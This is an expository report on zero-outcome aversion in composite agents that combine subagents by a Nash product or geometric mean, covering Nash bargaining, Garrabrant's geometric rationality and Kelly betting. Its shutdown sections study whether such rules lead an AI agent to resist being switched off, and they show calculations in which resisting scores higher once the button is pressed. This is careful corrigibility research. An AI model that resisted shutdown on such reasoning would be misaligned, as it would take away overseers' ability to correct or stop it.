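# Zero-outcome aversion in agents that combine subagents by a Nash product or geometric mean

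## Agents made of subagents, and the Nash product that joins them

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options according to preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the standard model, an agent has one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A *composite agent* makes choices that combine the interests of several *subagents*, or *members*, each with its own utility function and share in the decision.

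One family of rules scores each option by multiplying the subagents' gains. An option that leaves one subagent with no gain therefore scores zero, however well the others do, and ranks below every option from which all subagents gain at least a little. This tendency is called *zero-outcome aversion*. It can look like sensible protection for the weakest subagent or like an absurd overreaction to one subagent's bad luck. It may also make a machine averse to being switched off, if some part of the machine gains nothing from it.

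### Why treat one agent as several

People are an obvious example of agents made of subagents. Someone who wants to finish a novel and also wants to sleep is one agent, but the two wants compete for the same evening. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this description to language models. They observe that humans have cooperative drives as well as violent and exploitative ones, and that a language model may likewise encode several competing tendencies, perhaps including one towards self-preservation.

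Divided agents of this kind may not stay divided. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences, illustrates this with two people sharing a pizza. John and David can each veto any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both can do better by signing a randomised contract, under which John gives up the first veto with some probability and David gives up the second with another. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Subagents therefore have a reason to keep making such contracts until they jointly act as a single utility maximiser.

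The individual members still matter. Many contracts would improve on the starting position, some favoring John and others David, and the essay leaves the choice among them open as a bargaining problem.

### Utilities without a zero or a unit

Bargaining seems to require comparing what each member gets, but utility functions do not provide that comparison. Suppose a member likes coffee best and water least, and is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water. Tea's utility must then be halfway between the other two. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 for coffee, tea and water express this, and so do 1, −1 and −3. More generally, Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function *u* describes someone's preferences over lotteries, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in where zero lies and how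 large a degree is.

Saying that one subagent gets twice as much as another, or that one gets nothing, thus has no meaning until someone adds a convention. Only the second claim matters for zero-outcome aversion.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way to their mutual benefit. Each possible agreement gives a pair of expected utilities, and these pairs form the feasible set. The two may also agree to let a lottery decide between agreements, so the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edge, which guarantees that a best point exists. The *disagreement point* is the utility each member gets if they reach no agreement, and a member's *gain* is its expected utility minus its utility there. The disagreement point gives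 each member's utility scale the zero it lacked, though the unit is still arbitrary.

Nash set out conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and worked out which solutions meet them. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) lists four in their modern form. Pareto optimality requires that no other feasible agreement would make one member better off without making another worse off. Symmetry requires that both sides come out equal when the problem looks the same from both sides. Scale invariance requires that changing the zero or unit of someone's utility function not change the agreement. (Nash built this condition into his set-up and did not number it.) Contraction independence requires that if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the members still choose it. This last axiom is the contested one, and the dispute over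 it prompted Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky to propose a rival solution in 1975.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the feasible point that maximises the product of the gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1)\,(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the disagreement utilities and neither member may fall below its own. The restriction is necessary because two losses also multiply to a positive number.

To prove this, we can put the disagreement point at zero and choose units so that the feasible point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). The whole feasible set then lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If some feasible point lay above the line, the members could, by convexity, move a small step from (1, 1) towards it and raise the product. We can therefore enclose the feasible set in a large square that is symmetric between the members and has one side on that line. If every point of the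 square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would make (1, 1) the solution. Since (1, 1) is also in the smaller feasible set, it is the solution there too, by contraction independence.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife in exchange for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. On the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12, and Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56.

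### Weights, and what moves the answer

Members need not have equal power. The weighted *Nash product* raises each gain to the power of that member's *weight*,

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{w_i},$$

with positive weights that sum to one. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterised the solutions that remain when one drops symmetry and keeps Nash's other axioms, and showed that replication produces the same solutions. A member with weight 2/3 facing one with weight 1/3 does as well as two identical members facing one.

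A composite agent has twelve free hours a week to split between painting and music. One member cares only about painting and the other only about music. Each gets one unit of utility per hour of its activity, and both get zero if they disagree. With equal weights and *x* hours of painting, the rule maximises *x*(12 − *x*), so each member gets six hours. Multiplying the painting member's utility by ten does not change this split, because 10*x*(12 − *x*) also peaks at *x* = 6.

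If we return to the old units but the painting member would get four hours even without an agreement, the rule maximises (*x* − 4)(12 − *x*), and painting gets eight hours. Neither member's preferences have changed, but a week with four hours of painting and eight of music, which used to score 32, now scores zero. The change in baseline alone has made it a *zero outcome*, one in which at least one member's gain is exactly zero. Raising the painting member's weight to 2/3, with the baseline back at zero, also gives painting eight hours, but it does not make that week a zero outcome.

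Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the Nash bargaining outcome, but changing the function's shape can. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. With payoffs of 1 − *t* for the Union and *t* for the candidate, they settle on 1/2, and doubling the Union's payoff leaves them there. If the candidate's payoff is √*t* instead, the tariff drops to 1/3. The square root makes the candidate more averse to risk, which changes how it would choose among lotteries and gets it a worse deal.

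### The geometric expectation

An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. The *geometric expectation* raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

$$\prod_i x_i^{p_i} = \exp\Big(\sum_i p_i \ln x_i\Big).$$

A gamble that yields 16 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4 has an ordinary expectation of 12.25 and a geometric expectation of 16^(3/4) × 1^(1/4) = 8. If the 1 becomes a 0, the ordinary expectation drops only to 12, but the geometric expectation drops to 0, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

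The weighted Nash product has this form, with weights in place of probabilities. Scott Garrabrant's essay sequence *Geometric Rationality* (2022) builds a theory on the resemblance. It groups together techniques that tend to maximise a geometric expectation, including Nash bargaining and the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that never stakes everything on an uncertain bet. On this reading, Nash bargaining is the policy of someone who chooses for the whole group without knowing which member they will be, treats each member's weight as the probability of being that member, and maximises the geometric expectation of the gains. With equal weights, this expectation is the ordinary geometric mean of the gains.

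Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* turns the idea into a definition of a composite agent's preferences. To score a lottery, first take each member's ordinary expected utility over the outcomes, then take the geometric expectation of those figures over the members. The example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom Garrabrant treats as one agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and a job offer might take them both to California. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story, with equal weights and gains measured from zero:

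| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If the only options are Atlanta and Boston, the couple chooses Boston, whose product is 4 to Atlanta's 3. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the offer comes through and they go to California. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 2 and Bob 8.4, a product of 16.8. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, a product of about 18. They therefore choose Atlanta as the fallback. Because Bob does so well if they go to California, Alice gets her preferred city if they don't.

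No single expected-utility maximiser behaves like this. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a preference between two options cannot flip when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. Garrabrant rejects the axiom, arguing that the couple has a legitimate concern for fairness across possible worlds. Economists have run into the same conflict. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is consistent with rationality when an arbitrator uses it to evaluate all the alternatives and then select the best.

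### Adding instead of multiplying

A group can keep the standard theory by adding its members' utilities instead of multiplying them. The economist John Harsanyi proved the central theorem for this approach in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that the members and the group all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the group prefers whatever every member prefers. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes another of his arguments, from impersonal choice, which arrives at the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities, where Garrabrant's arrives at the geometric mean. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes addition as the most commonly accepted method of compromise across the social sciences,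 philosophy and AI development.

Maximizing the sum of utilities can leave a member with no gain. If the utilities in Nash's barter example are taken at face value and weighted equally, the largest possible total gain is 18. One way to reach it is for Jack to trade the pen, the toy and the knife for the book alone, which gives Bill a gain of 18 and Jack a gain of zero. Gains of 14 and 4 give the same total, so the sum rule ranks the two deals equally. It ranks Nash's agreement, with gains of 12 and 5, slightly lower because the total is 17.

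Like Harsanyi's rule, Nash's solution maximises a sum of the members' utilities once they are suitably rescaled, as Nash's proof shows. In the barter case, it is enough to divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. The rules differ in when the scales are fixed. Harsanyi's weights are set before anyone knows the options, so a member can lose everything if the options happen to be unfavourable to it. The scales implicit in Nash's solution depend on the options, and they shift in favour of a member that is close to getting nothing.

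### The question of shutdown

That protection becomes a worry when the composite agent is a machine and one of its options is to let someone turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the word *corrigible* for a system that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. By their definition, such a system also avoids deceiving its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control over any new systems it builds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, presents alongside it a narrower definition by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, built around a shutdown button. From here on, this report follows Thornley in calling an agent corrigible if it shuts down when told to and does not try to influence whether it is told to.

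Soares and colleagues argue that an ordinary utility maximiser fails this test by default, since for almost any utility function it can achieve more by continuing to run. Thorstad objects that this argument generalises too quickly from one goal to all of an agent's goals. Survival may serve one goal, while another, such as respecting what people want, may give the agent a reason not to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that we cannot say whether the agent will resist until we know what its goals are and how much weight each has.

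For a composite agent, the rule that combines the goals matters as much as their weights. Suppose one member wants only to keep working, so that shutdown would give it nothing it wants. A small enough weight makes its loss negligible in a weighted sum, but not in a Nash product, where weights are exponents and zero raised to any positive power is zero. If shutdown leaves that member exactly at its disagreement point, obeying a shutdown order scores zero, and any way of staying on that gives every member a small gain scores higher. This raises the question of whether a product rule makes an agent resist shutdown.

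## How heavily a zero counts: averaging over members and over outcomes

An agent that leaves its off switch alone accepts some chance of being shut down, so its choice depends on how a product rule scores a zero outcome that may never happen. Scoring an option takes two averages, one over the members, which is always a product or a geometric mean, and one over the possible outcomes, which can be ordinary or geometric. If the average over outcomes is ordinary, the order of the two averages matters. Depending on these choices, a 1 per cent chance of a zero outcome either lowers an option's score by about 1 per cent or reduces it to zero.

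### One gamble, three scores

Suppose a composite agent has two equally weighted members. If it runs, they gain 9 and 4, which have a geometric mean of 6. If it shuts down, which happens with probability *p*, both gain 0.

Nash averages over outcomes first. His utilities attach to what he calls anticipations, which are states of expectation that may include chances. Someone who knows that a coin toss will bring them either a Buick or a Cadillac has one such anticipation, with a utility of its own. The Nash product therefore multiplies the members' *expected* gains. If $g_i(o)$ is member *i*'s gain in outcome *o*, and $p_o$ is the probability of that outcome, the score is

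$$\prod_i \Big(\sum_o p_o\, g_i(o)\Big)^{w_i}.$$

We can call this the *expected-gains rule*. In the example, the members' expected gains are 9(1 − *p*) and 4(1 − *p*), so the score is 6(1 − *p*). A 1 per cent risk of shutdown lowers the score by 1 per cent, from 6 to 5.94. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that valued running at 6 and shutdown at 0 would lose the same amount.

The *expected-product rule* reverses the order. It multiplies the gains within each outcome and then takes the ordinary expectation of the products:

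$$\sum_o p_o \prod_i g_i(o).$$

The product is 36 if the agent runs and 0 if it shuts down, so the score is 36(1 − *p*). A 1 per cent risk again costs 1 per cent of the score. (A model of a shutdown button, discussed later in this report, uses this rule.)

One of these 1 per cent losses is in a geometric mean and the other is in a product, so they are not quite the same. We can compare them by the largest cut in both members' gains that the agent would accept to remove the risk. This is 1 per cent under the expected-gains rule but only about half of 1 per cent under the expected-product rule, because cutting both gains by half of 1 per cent lowers their product by about 1 per cent.

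For the same reason, anyone who averages products over outcomes has to decide whether to take the root first. A coin toss between products of 100 and 0 has a higher average product than a sure product of 36 (50 against 36), but a lower average geometric mean (5 against 6). The expected-gains rule avoids this problem because it takes the root last, which cannot change the ranking.

The third rule uses the geometric expectation throughout:

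$$\prod_i \prod_o g_i(o)^{\,w_i p_o}.$$

This is the *Kelly rule*, named after the Kelly criterion, which treats a gambler's wealth the same way. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet. Staking everything multiplies wealth by 1.2 on average, but the geometric expectation is 2^0.6 × 0^0.4, which is zero. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes a fifth of their wealth, for a geometric expectation of about 1.02 times the starting wealth.

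For shutdown, the Kelly rule gives a score of 6^(1−*p*) × 0^*p*. The score is 6 when *p* is zero and 0 for every *p* above zero, even one in a trillion. Only an exact zero has this effect. If shutdown left each member with a gain of 0.001, a 1 per cent risk would lower the score from 6 to about 5.5.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an essay that rebuilds Garrabrant's theory, relays an idea that helps explain the difference. We can think of each outcome a gambler foresees as a party that owns a share of the gambler's wealth. Kelly betting is then a Nash bargain among these parties, weighted by their probabilities. In the same way, the composite agent's two members become four parties, one for each member if the agent runs and one for each member if it shuts down. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the first member's shutdown party has a weight of only 0.005. But that party gains nothing,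 and zero to the power of 0.005 is zero, so the whole product is zero.

### When only one member loses

Now suppose that shutdown reduces the first member's gain to zero but the second keeps its gain of 4. Under the expected-gains rule, the first member expects 9(1 − *p*), the second expects 4, and the score is 6√(1 − *p*). The expected-product rule still gives 36(1 − *p*), because 0 × 4 and 0 × 0 are both zero. The Kelly rule still gives zero for any positive risk.

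| Chance of shutdown | Expected gains, both lose | Expected gains, only the first loses | Expected product, either case | Kelly, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| 1% | 5.94 | 5.97 | 35.64 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 4.24 | 18 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the first member loses, the expected-gains rule penalizes small risks especially lightly. The slope of 6√(1 − *p*) is −3/√(1 − *p*), so the first percentage point of risk lowers the value by about 0.03. The slope steepens without limit only as *p* approaches one. The last percentage point lowers the value by 0.6, as much as the first nineteen combined.

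Under this rule, then, the composite agent will accept almost any other loss to keep a member's small chance of getting something from falling to zero, but it has no special aversion to a small chance that one member will get nothing. An agent that follows the Kelly rule avoids going from no risk of ending with nothing to even a small one.

### A veto over sure outcomes

Without uncertainty, the three rules rank options identically, and all three give extreme results. If each of two members gains 0.001, the geometric mean of their gains is 0.001. If the first gains nothing and the second gains one billion, the geometric mean is zero. The agent therefore chooses the gains of 0.001 each, however large the second member's gain would be in the other option.

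*On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2025) gives an example of how much total value a group dividing indivisible goods can lose by avoiding zeros. The example works for any group of four or more. Suppose there are ten people and ten goods. Person 1 values only good 1, at 10. Everyone else values only two goods, the one with their own number at 1 and the one numbered one lower at 9. The only way to give everyone something they value is for each person to take the good with their own number, for a total of 19.

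In the alternative allocation, person 1 keeps good 1, persons 3 to 10 each take the good they value at 9, and person 10 also keeps good 10. The total rises to 83, and only person 2 loses, dropping from 1 to 0. The product of the gains is 10 in the first allocation and 0 in the second, so the product rule picks the first.

A member with a weight of 1/100 can veto a sure option as completely as one with a weight of 1/2, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

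A member's weight does matter when outcomes are uncertain. Under the expected-gains rule, a risk *p* of getting nothing multiplies the score by (1 − *p*) raised to the member's weight, if everyone else's gains stay the same. The score therefore falls to zero only if the member is certain to get nothing. For a member with a weight of 1/100, a 99 per cent risk lowers the score by only 4.5 per cent. Even if the member's chance of gaining anything drops to one in a million, the score keeps 87 per cent of its value.

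*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* works out how large a chance each member should get in a case where each cares only about having its own action chosen. The product is largest when each action's probability equals the weight of the member that wants it, so a member with a weight of 1/100 gets its way 1% of the time.

Allowing lotteries can also change the result in the most extreme examples. In the choice between two tiny gains and a billion for one member, suppose the agent can toss a coin to decide. The first member then expects 0.0005 and the second about 500 million, and the geometric mean of these is 500. Under the expected-gains rule, the toss is therefore far better than either option. Under the other two rules, it is worse than the two tiny gains, because its expected product is half as large and its Kelly score is zero.

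Similarly, if the group could draw lots between the two allocations of the ten goods, the expected-gains rule would give everyone their own-numbered good only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, person 2 would get nothing. Nash allowed for such bargains, noting that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains in the end.

Not everyone who uses the product rule accepts lotteries, though. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016), Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues use it to choose allocations without lotteries. They designed their method for Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods such as inherited furniture, and they consider lotteries hardly appropriate there because people use the result only once. Someone with a one-in-eight chance will probably get nothing, with no later draw to make up for it. An agent that makes many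 similar decisions has more reason to accept a lottery.

The number of vetoes also depends on how finely we divide the agent. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes ten equally weighted members that each care about one resource, such as dollars, bananas or pearls, when each action can produce only one resource. The agent may then spread its choices evenly over the ten actions and never maximise anything. Garrabrant's answer is to group some interests inside one member, which adds them up in the ordinary way. An interest inside that member can then get nothing without setting the score to zero. Whether a wish to keep running can veto a sure shutdown therefore depends partly on whether it is a separate member or one of several interests inside a member.

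### When no option gives every member a gain

Sometimes every option leaves at least one member with nothing. All the scores are then zero, so the product gives the agent no reason to choose one option over another, and shutting down scores no worse than running.

Nash excluded this situation by considering only cases in which both people could gain. Lotteries make that assumption easier to satisfy. If two people want a single indivisible good, every sure allocation leaves one of them with nothing, but a coin toss gives both an expected gain. More generally, if each member has some option from which it gains and no other member loses, a lottery over those options gives every member an expected gain. Under the expected-gains rule, the situation therefore arises only when some member cannot gain unless another falls below its disagreement point. A lottery doesn't help under the other two rules,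 because it only mixes outcomes that already score zero.

When lotteries are unavailable, the rule needs a way to break ties. Caragiannis and colleagues first find the largest set of people who can all get something together, then maximise the product of gains within that set. Celine and colleagues point out that without some such addition, the product rule can lose a fairness property it otherwise guarantees, *envy-freeness up to one good*. This property requires that any envy one person feels towards another would disappear if we removed a single good from the other's bundle.

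Garrabrant ran into the same problem in *The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality*, which uses a geometric expectation to update beliefs. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 50 per cent, snow 30 and sun 20, then learns that it is not sunny. We can treat each kind of weather as a party whose weight is its old probability and whose gain is its new one. Sun's new probability has to be zero, so every candidate set of new beliefs scores zero. Garrabrant solves this by leaving sun a small probability, finding the best beliefs under that restriction, and letting the small probability shrink towards zero. Rain ends up with 62.5 per cent and snow with 37.5, which matches Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

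This method also applies to composite agents. Replacing each zero gain with a tiny gain ε makes an option's score equal to ε raised to the combined weight of the members who get nothing, multiplied by the other members' part of the product. As ε shrinks, the best options are those where the members who get nothing have the least combined weight, and the other members' part of the product breaks ties. If the weights are equal, this amounts to the tie-break that Caragiannis and colleagues use. A member that gets nothing under every option does not affect the comparison.

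### Which axiom each rule breaks

Garrabrant's formal definition belongs with the expected-gains rule. A preference ordering over lotteries is *geometrically rational* if there is a probability distribution *P* over utility functions, each with values in an interval, such that for any lotteries *L* and *M*

$$L \preceq M \iff \mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim L}\,U(O)\;\le\;\mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim M}\,U(O).$$

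Here 𝔼 is the ordinary expectation over outcomes and 𝔾 is the geometric expectation over utility functions. Each utility function is a member of the composite agent, and its probability under *P* is its weight. The definition has no separate disagreement point, so the zero of each utility function serves as one. If *P* assigns probability 1 to one function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Every such maximiser is therefore geometrically rational, but the converse does not hold. Garrabrant offered the definition for a single essay and did not consider it good enough for general use.

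Expected-utility maximisers are the agents that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. Two of these matter here. Independence, which Garrabrant rejects, concerns mixing in a third option. Continuity requires that a good enough alternative can always outweigh a small enough chance of the worst outcome.

The expected-gains rule breaks independence, as Garrabrant's couple did when the chance of a job in California changed their choice between Atlanta and Boston. The coin toss that scored 500 also breaks it. Suppose an agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*. If each option has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by *A*, the first is still *A* for certain and the second becomes a coin toss between *A* and *B*. Independence requires the agent to like *A* at least as much as the toss, so the agent can never prefer a toss to both of its outcomes.

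This rule satisfies continuity. In the first shutdown example, the score 6(1 − *p*) passes through every value between 6 and 0, so an agent with a sure alternative worth 3 is indifferent when the risk is 50 per cent. Sprumont (2017), in *Relative Nash welfarism*, studies a rule of the same form, which ranks lotteries by the product of the members' expected utilities, each measured from that member's own zero point. Sprumont (2018) considers choices with subjective probabilities and characterises a weighted product by three conditions, one of which is a continuity axiom.

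Under the Kelly rule, continuity fails when zero is a possible outcome. No level of risk makes a gamble between 6 and 0 as good as a sure 3, because any positive chance of 0 drops the gamble's score from 6 to 0. A sure gain of a millionth for each member scores higher than a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of shutdown. A later section covers the dispute over whether this is a fault in the rule.

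In the comments on Garrabrant's essay, one reader asked why the definition combines two kinds of average instead of using the geometric one throughout, as Kelly betting does. The reader noted that Kelly betting never favours a lottery over both of its outcomes, and that it gives up continuity instead of independence. Another reader asked how Kelly betting fitted the definition. The answer was that the definition is mainly about Nash bargaining, and that Kelly betting is compatible with the VNM axioms because it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

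Both comments on whether Kelly betting satisfies the axioms are right within limits, though they seem to disagree. While wealth stays above zero, its logarithm is an ordinary utility function and all four axioms hold. An outcome of exactly zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, which no finite utility function can represent, so continuity fails.

Strictly speaking, independence fails there as well. An agent may prefer 6 to 3, but once we mix a small chance of zero into both, both score zero and the preference disappears. If we add a tie-break, so that the agent first minimises the probability of zero and then compares the remaining outcomes by their logarithms, independence holds again, but continuity still fails.

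The expected-product rule breaks neither axiom, because it is ordinary expected-utility maximisation with the product of the gains as the utility function. But the agent may overrule a unanimous preference. For example, the agent might have to choose between a sure gain of 4 for each of two members and a coin toss that gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both members prefer the toss, which gives each an expected gain of 5. The agent refuses it, because the product is zero whichever way the coin lands, while the sure option has a product of 16. We should expect this from Harsanyi's theorem, since a product is not a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

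### After the coin has landed

Because it breaks independence, the expected-gains rule can also rank a coin toss as the best choice beforehand but score the result very badly once the coin has landed. In the example with the billion, if the coin favours the second member, the first is certain to get nothing. An agent that rescored its options at that point would score this result zero and prefer to toss again.

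Critics use this sort of inconsistency to build a *Dutch book*, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one even though together they are sure to cost it money. Suppose the job in California falls through and Garrabrant's couple is due to move to Atlanta. A trader offers them Boston instead for a penny. Boston scores 4 and Atlanta 3 on the earlier figures, so the couple would pay if they recalculated from scratch.

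Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that also covered the worlds in which Bob gets California, and they still count those worlds after learning that they are not in one. Garrabrant calls such an agent *updateless*. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* observes that such an agent has to keep track of the plan it is carrying out and not treat each decision in isolation.

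This makes a large difference for shutdown. In the earlier example, both members lose everything if the agent obeys, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone presses the button. A plan to obey scores 5.94. If resisting would save 1 per cent of the usual gains, or 0.09 for one member and 0.04 for the other, a plan to resist scores 5.9406, which is about a hundredth of 1 per cent higher. An updateless agent would plan to obey if preparing to resist lowered the members' ordinary gains by even slightly more than that.

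If an agent rescores its options after the button is pressed, obeying now scores zero and resisting scores 0.06. Resisting would still score higher no matter how much of that 0.06 the agent gave up to resist, as long as each member kept something.

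## The case for the zero as a guarantee to every member

Supporters of product rules see the refusal of zeros as a strength, even though an agent that would give up nearly everything to avoid a zero sounds badly designed. They have two main arguments, which support different rules. The consent argument is that a member that gets nothing has no reason to join the others or to keep cooperating with them. The survival argument is that an agent that keeps risking everything it has will eventually lose it.

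### What members would agree to

Suppose Carol and Dan ask an agent to divide $100 between them. Each values every dollar equally, and neither gets anything unless they agree. If the agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of 0.51 for Carol and 0.49 for Dan, each dollar adds slightly more to the sum when it goes to Carol, so she gets all $100. If we swap the weights, Dan gets it all. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent between all divisions, so no choice of weights makes it prefer a compromise.

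Under a Nash product, if Carol has weight *w* and gets *x* dollars, the agent maximises

$$x^{w}\,(100-x)^{1-w},$$

which peaks at *x* = 100*w*. It divides the money in proportion to the weights, $51 to $49. Moving a little weight from Carol to Dan moves a little money, whereas under the sum it can move the whole $100.

This example comes from the case for *geometric utilitarianism*, the view that we should rank outcomes by a weighted geometric mean of people's utilities. Its supporters argue that Carol and Dan could never agree on weights for a sum, because whoever had the smaller weight would get nothing, and with equal weights either of them might get nothing. Under the product, any positive weight brings some money, so both could accept a range of weights. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem is an impossibility result, showing that if a group must obey all the axioms of expected utility,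 its choices cannot represent a voluntary agreement between people in Carol and Dan's position.

The argument relies on Carol and Dan valuing money linearly. If each one's utility were the square root of the dollars received, the weighted sum would give Carol about $52 and Dan about $48, because each would value the first few dollars much more than later ones. Weighted sums leave members with nothing mainly when they value a resource linearly or it cannot be divided.

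Consent also requires less than the product rule provides. A member that gains exactly zero is as well off as it would be without the agreement, so it has no reason either to join or to refuse. To get Dan's consent, the agent could maximise the sum on condition that everyone gains at least a cent. Carol would then get $99.99 and Dan would get a cent, which is still better for him than no deal. Supporters of the product will reply that this is unfair to Dan, but that reply needs a premise about fairness in addition to consent. Using a product doesn't by itself exclude such a deal either, since a weight of 0.9999 for Carol produces the same division. More generally, any Pareto-optimal agreement from which everyone gains maximises a product for some set of weights.

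Unlike Carol and Dan, subagents may be unable to walk away, but they may be able to block one another, as John and David did with their vetoes over pizza toppings. The strength of the consent argument in practice therefore depends on how much a neglected member could obstruct the others.

Members can also consent to risks. If Carol and Dan want the same hat, Dan may agree to toss a coin for it, even though he may end up with nothing. Consent given in advance supports the expected-gains rule but not the Kelly rule, under which no chance of a zero outcome is acceptable. Whether Dan keeps his word after losing depends on whether the agreement binds him or he has something to gain from the next one.

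### Protection without a common scale

Garrabrant reaches the product another way, by asking what utilitarians and egalitarians could agree on. A utilitarian maximises average utility, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever has least. Both must first put everyone's utilities on a common scale, and a bad choice of scale lets one person's utility dominate the decision. In Garrabrant's examples from *Sesame Street*, Cookie Monster gets so much utility from each cookie that a utilitarian would spend almost everything on cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best possible world gives him only a minute amount of utility, so an egalitarian would spend almost everything on him.

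Both problems appear if we multiply Carol's utility by a million and keep the weights equal. The utilitarian rule now gives Carol all $100. The egalitarian rule gives her about a hundredth of a cent and Dan the rest, which makes their utilities equal. The Nash product still gives them $50 each.

Garrabrant shows that there is always a way to scale the members' utilities so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian both choose the Nash solution. The result assumes that the weights and zero points are already fixed, that lotteries are allowed, and that some option gives everyone a gain. Like Nash's own proof, the proof uses units in which every member gains exactly 1 at the Nash solution, and shows that no option can then have a weighted average gain above 1. The Nash solution is therefore the utilitarian choice. It is also the egalitarian choice, because if an option gave every member more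 than 1, the average would be above 1.

In Nash's barter example, this rescaling divides Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, so the Nash deal gives each of them 1. The deal with gains of 14 and 4 becomes 1.17 and 0.8, which is worse both in total and for the member with less. The deal that gives Bill 18 and Jack nothing becomes 1.5 and 0, which is even worse on both measures.

This is a good reason to use the product when nobody knows how to compare the members' utilities. Garrabrant picks the scale to fit the solution, so the argument will not persuade someone who has independent grounds for a particular scale, such as evidence that Cookie Monster enjoys cookies more than anyone else enjoys anything. The result also takes the zero points as given, and Garrabrant admits that the theory does not explain where they come from.

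### Never staking everything

The survival argument comes from gambling. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, considers a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the gambler gets the stake back plus ten times as much, and if it lands tails, the gambler loses the stake. Someone who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth will have it multiplied by either 1 + 10*f* or 1 − *f*. On average, it is multiplied by

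$$\tfrac12(1+10f)+\tfrac12(1-f)=1+\tfrac92 f,$$

which is largest when *f* is 1. The geometric expectation is

$$\sqrt{(1+10f)(1-f)}=\sqrt{1+9f-10f^2}.$$

The expression under the root is largest where its slope, 9 − 20*f*, is zero, so the Kelly stake is 9/20 of the gambler's wealth.

| Stake | Average multiplier per toss | Geometric expectation | Wealth after five heads and five tails |
|---|---|---|---|
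| 9/20 | 3.03 | 1.74 | 253 times the start |
| 9/10 | 5.05 | 1 | same as the start |
| Everything | 5.5 | 0 | nothing |

A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten coin tosses multiplies their wealth by 25 million on average. This average comes entirely from the one chance in 1,024 that all ten tosses land heads, which would multiply their wealth by 26 billion, because a single tails leaves them with nothing.

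Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proved the general result. His gambler has a private wire that brings the results of baseball games before bets close, but the wire sometimes makes mistakes. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital, but anyone who does so indefinitely goes broke with probability one. Kelly therefore looked at the long-run growth rate of the capital,

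$$G=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\log\frac{V_N}{V_0},$$

where $V_0$ is the starting capital and $V_N$ is the capital after *N* bets. Over many bets, the proportions of wins and losses settle down to their probabilities, so *G* equals the expected logarithm of the multiplier for a single bet. The fraction with the largest expected logarithm thus gives the fastest growth. With probability one, a gambler who uses it eventually gets ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

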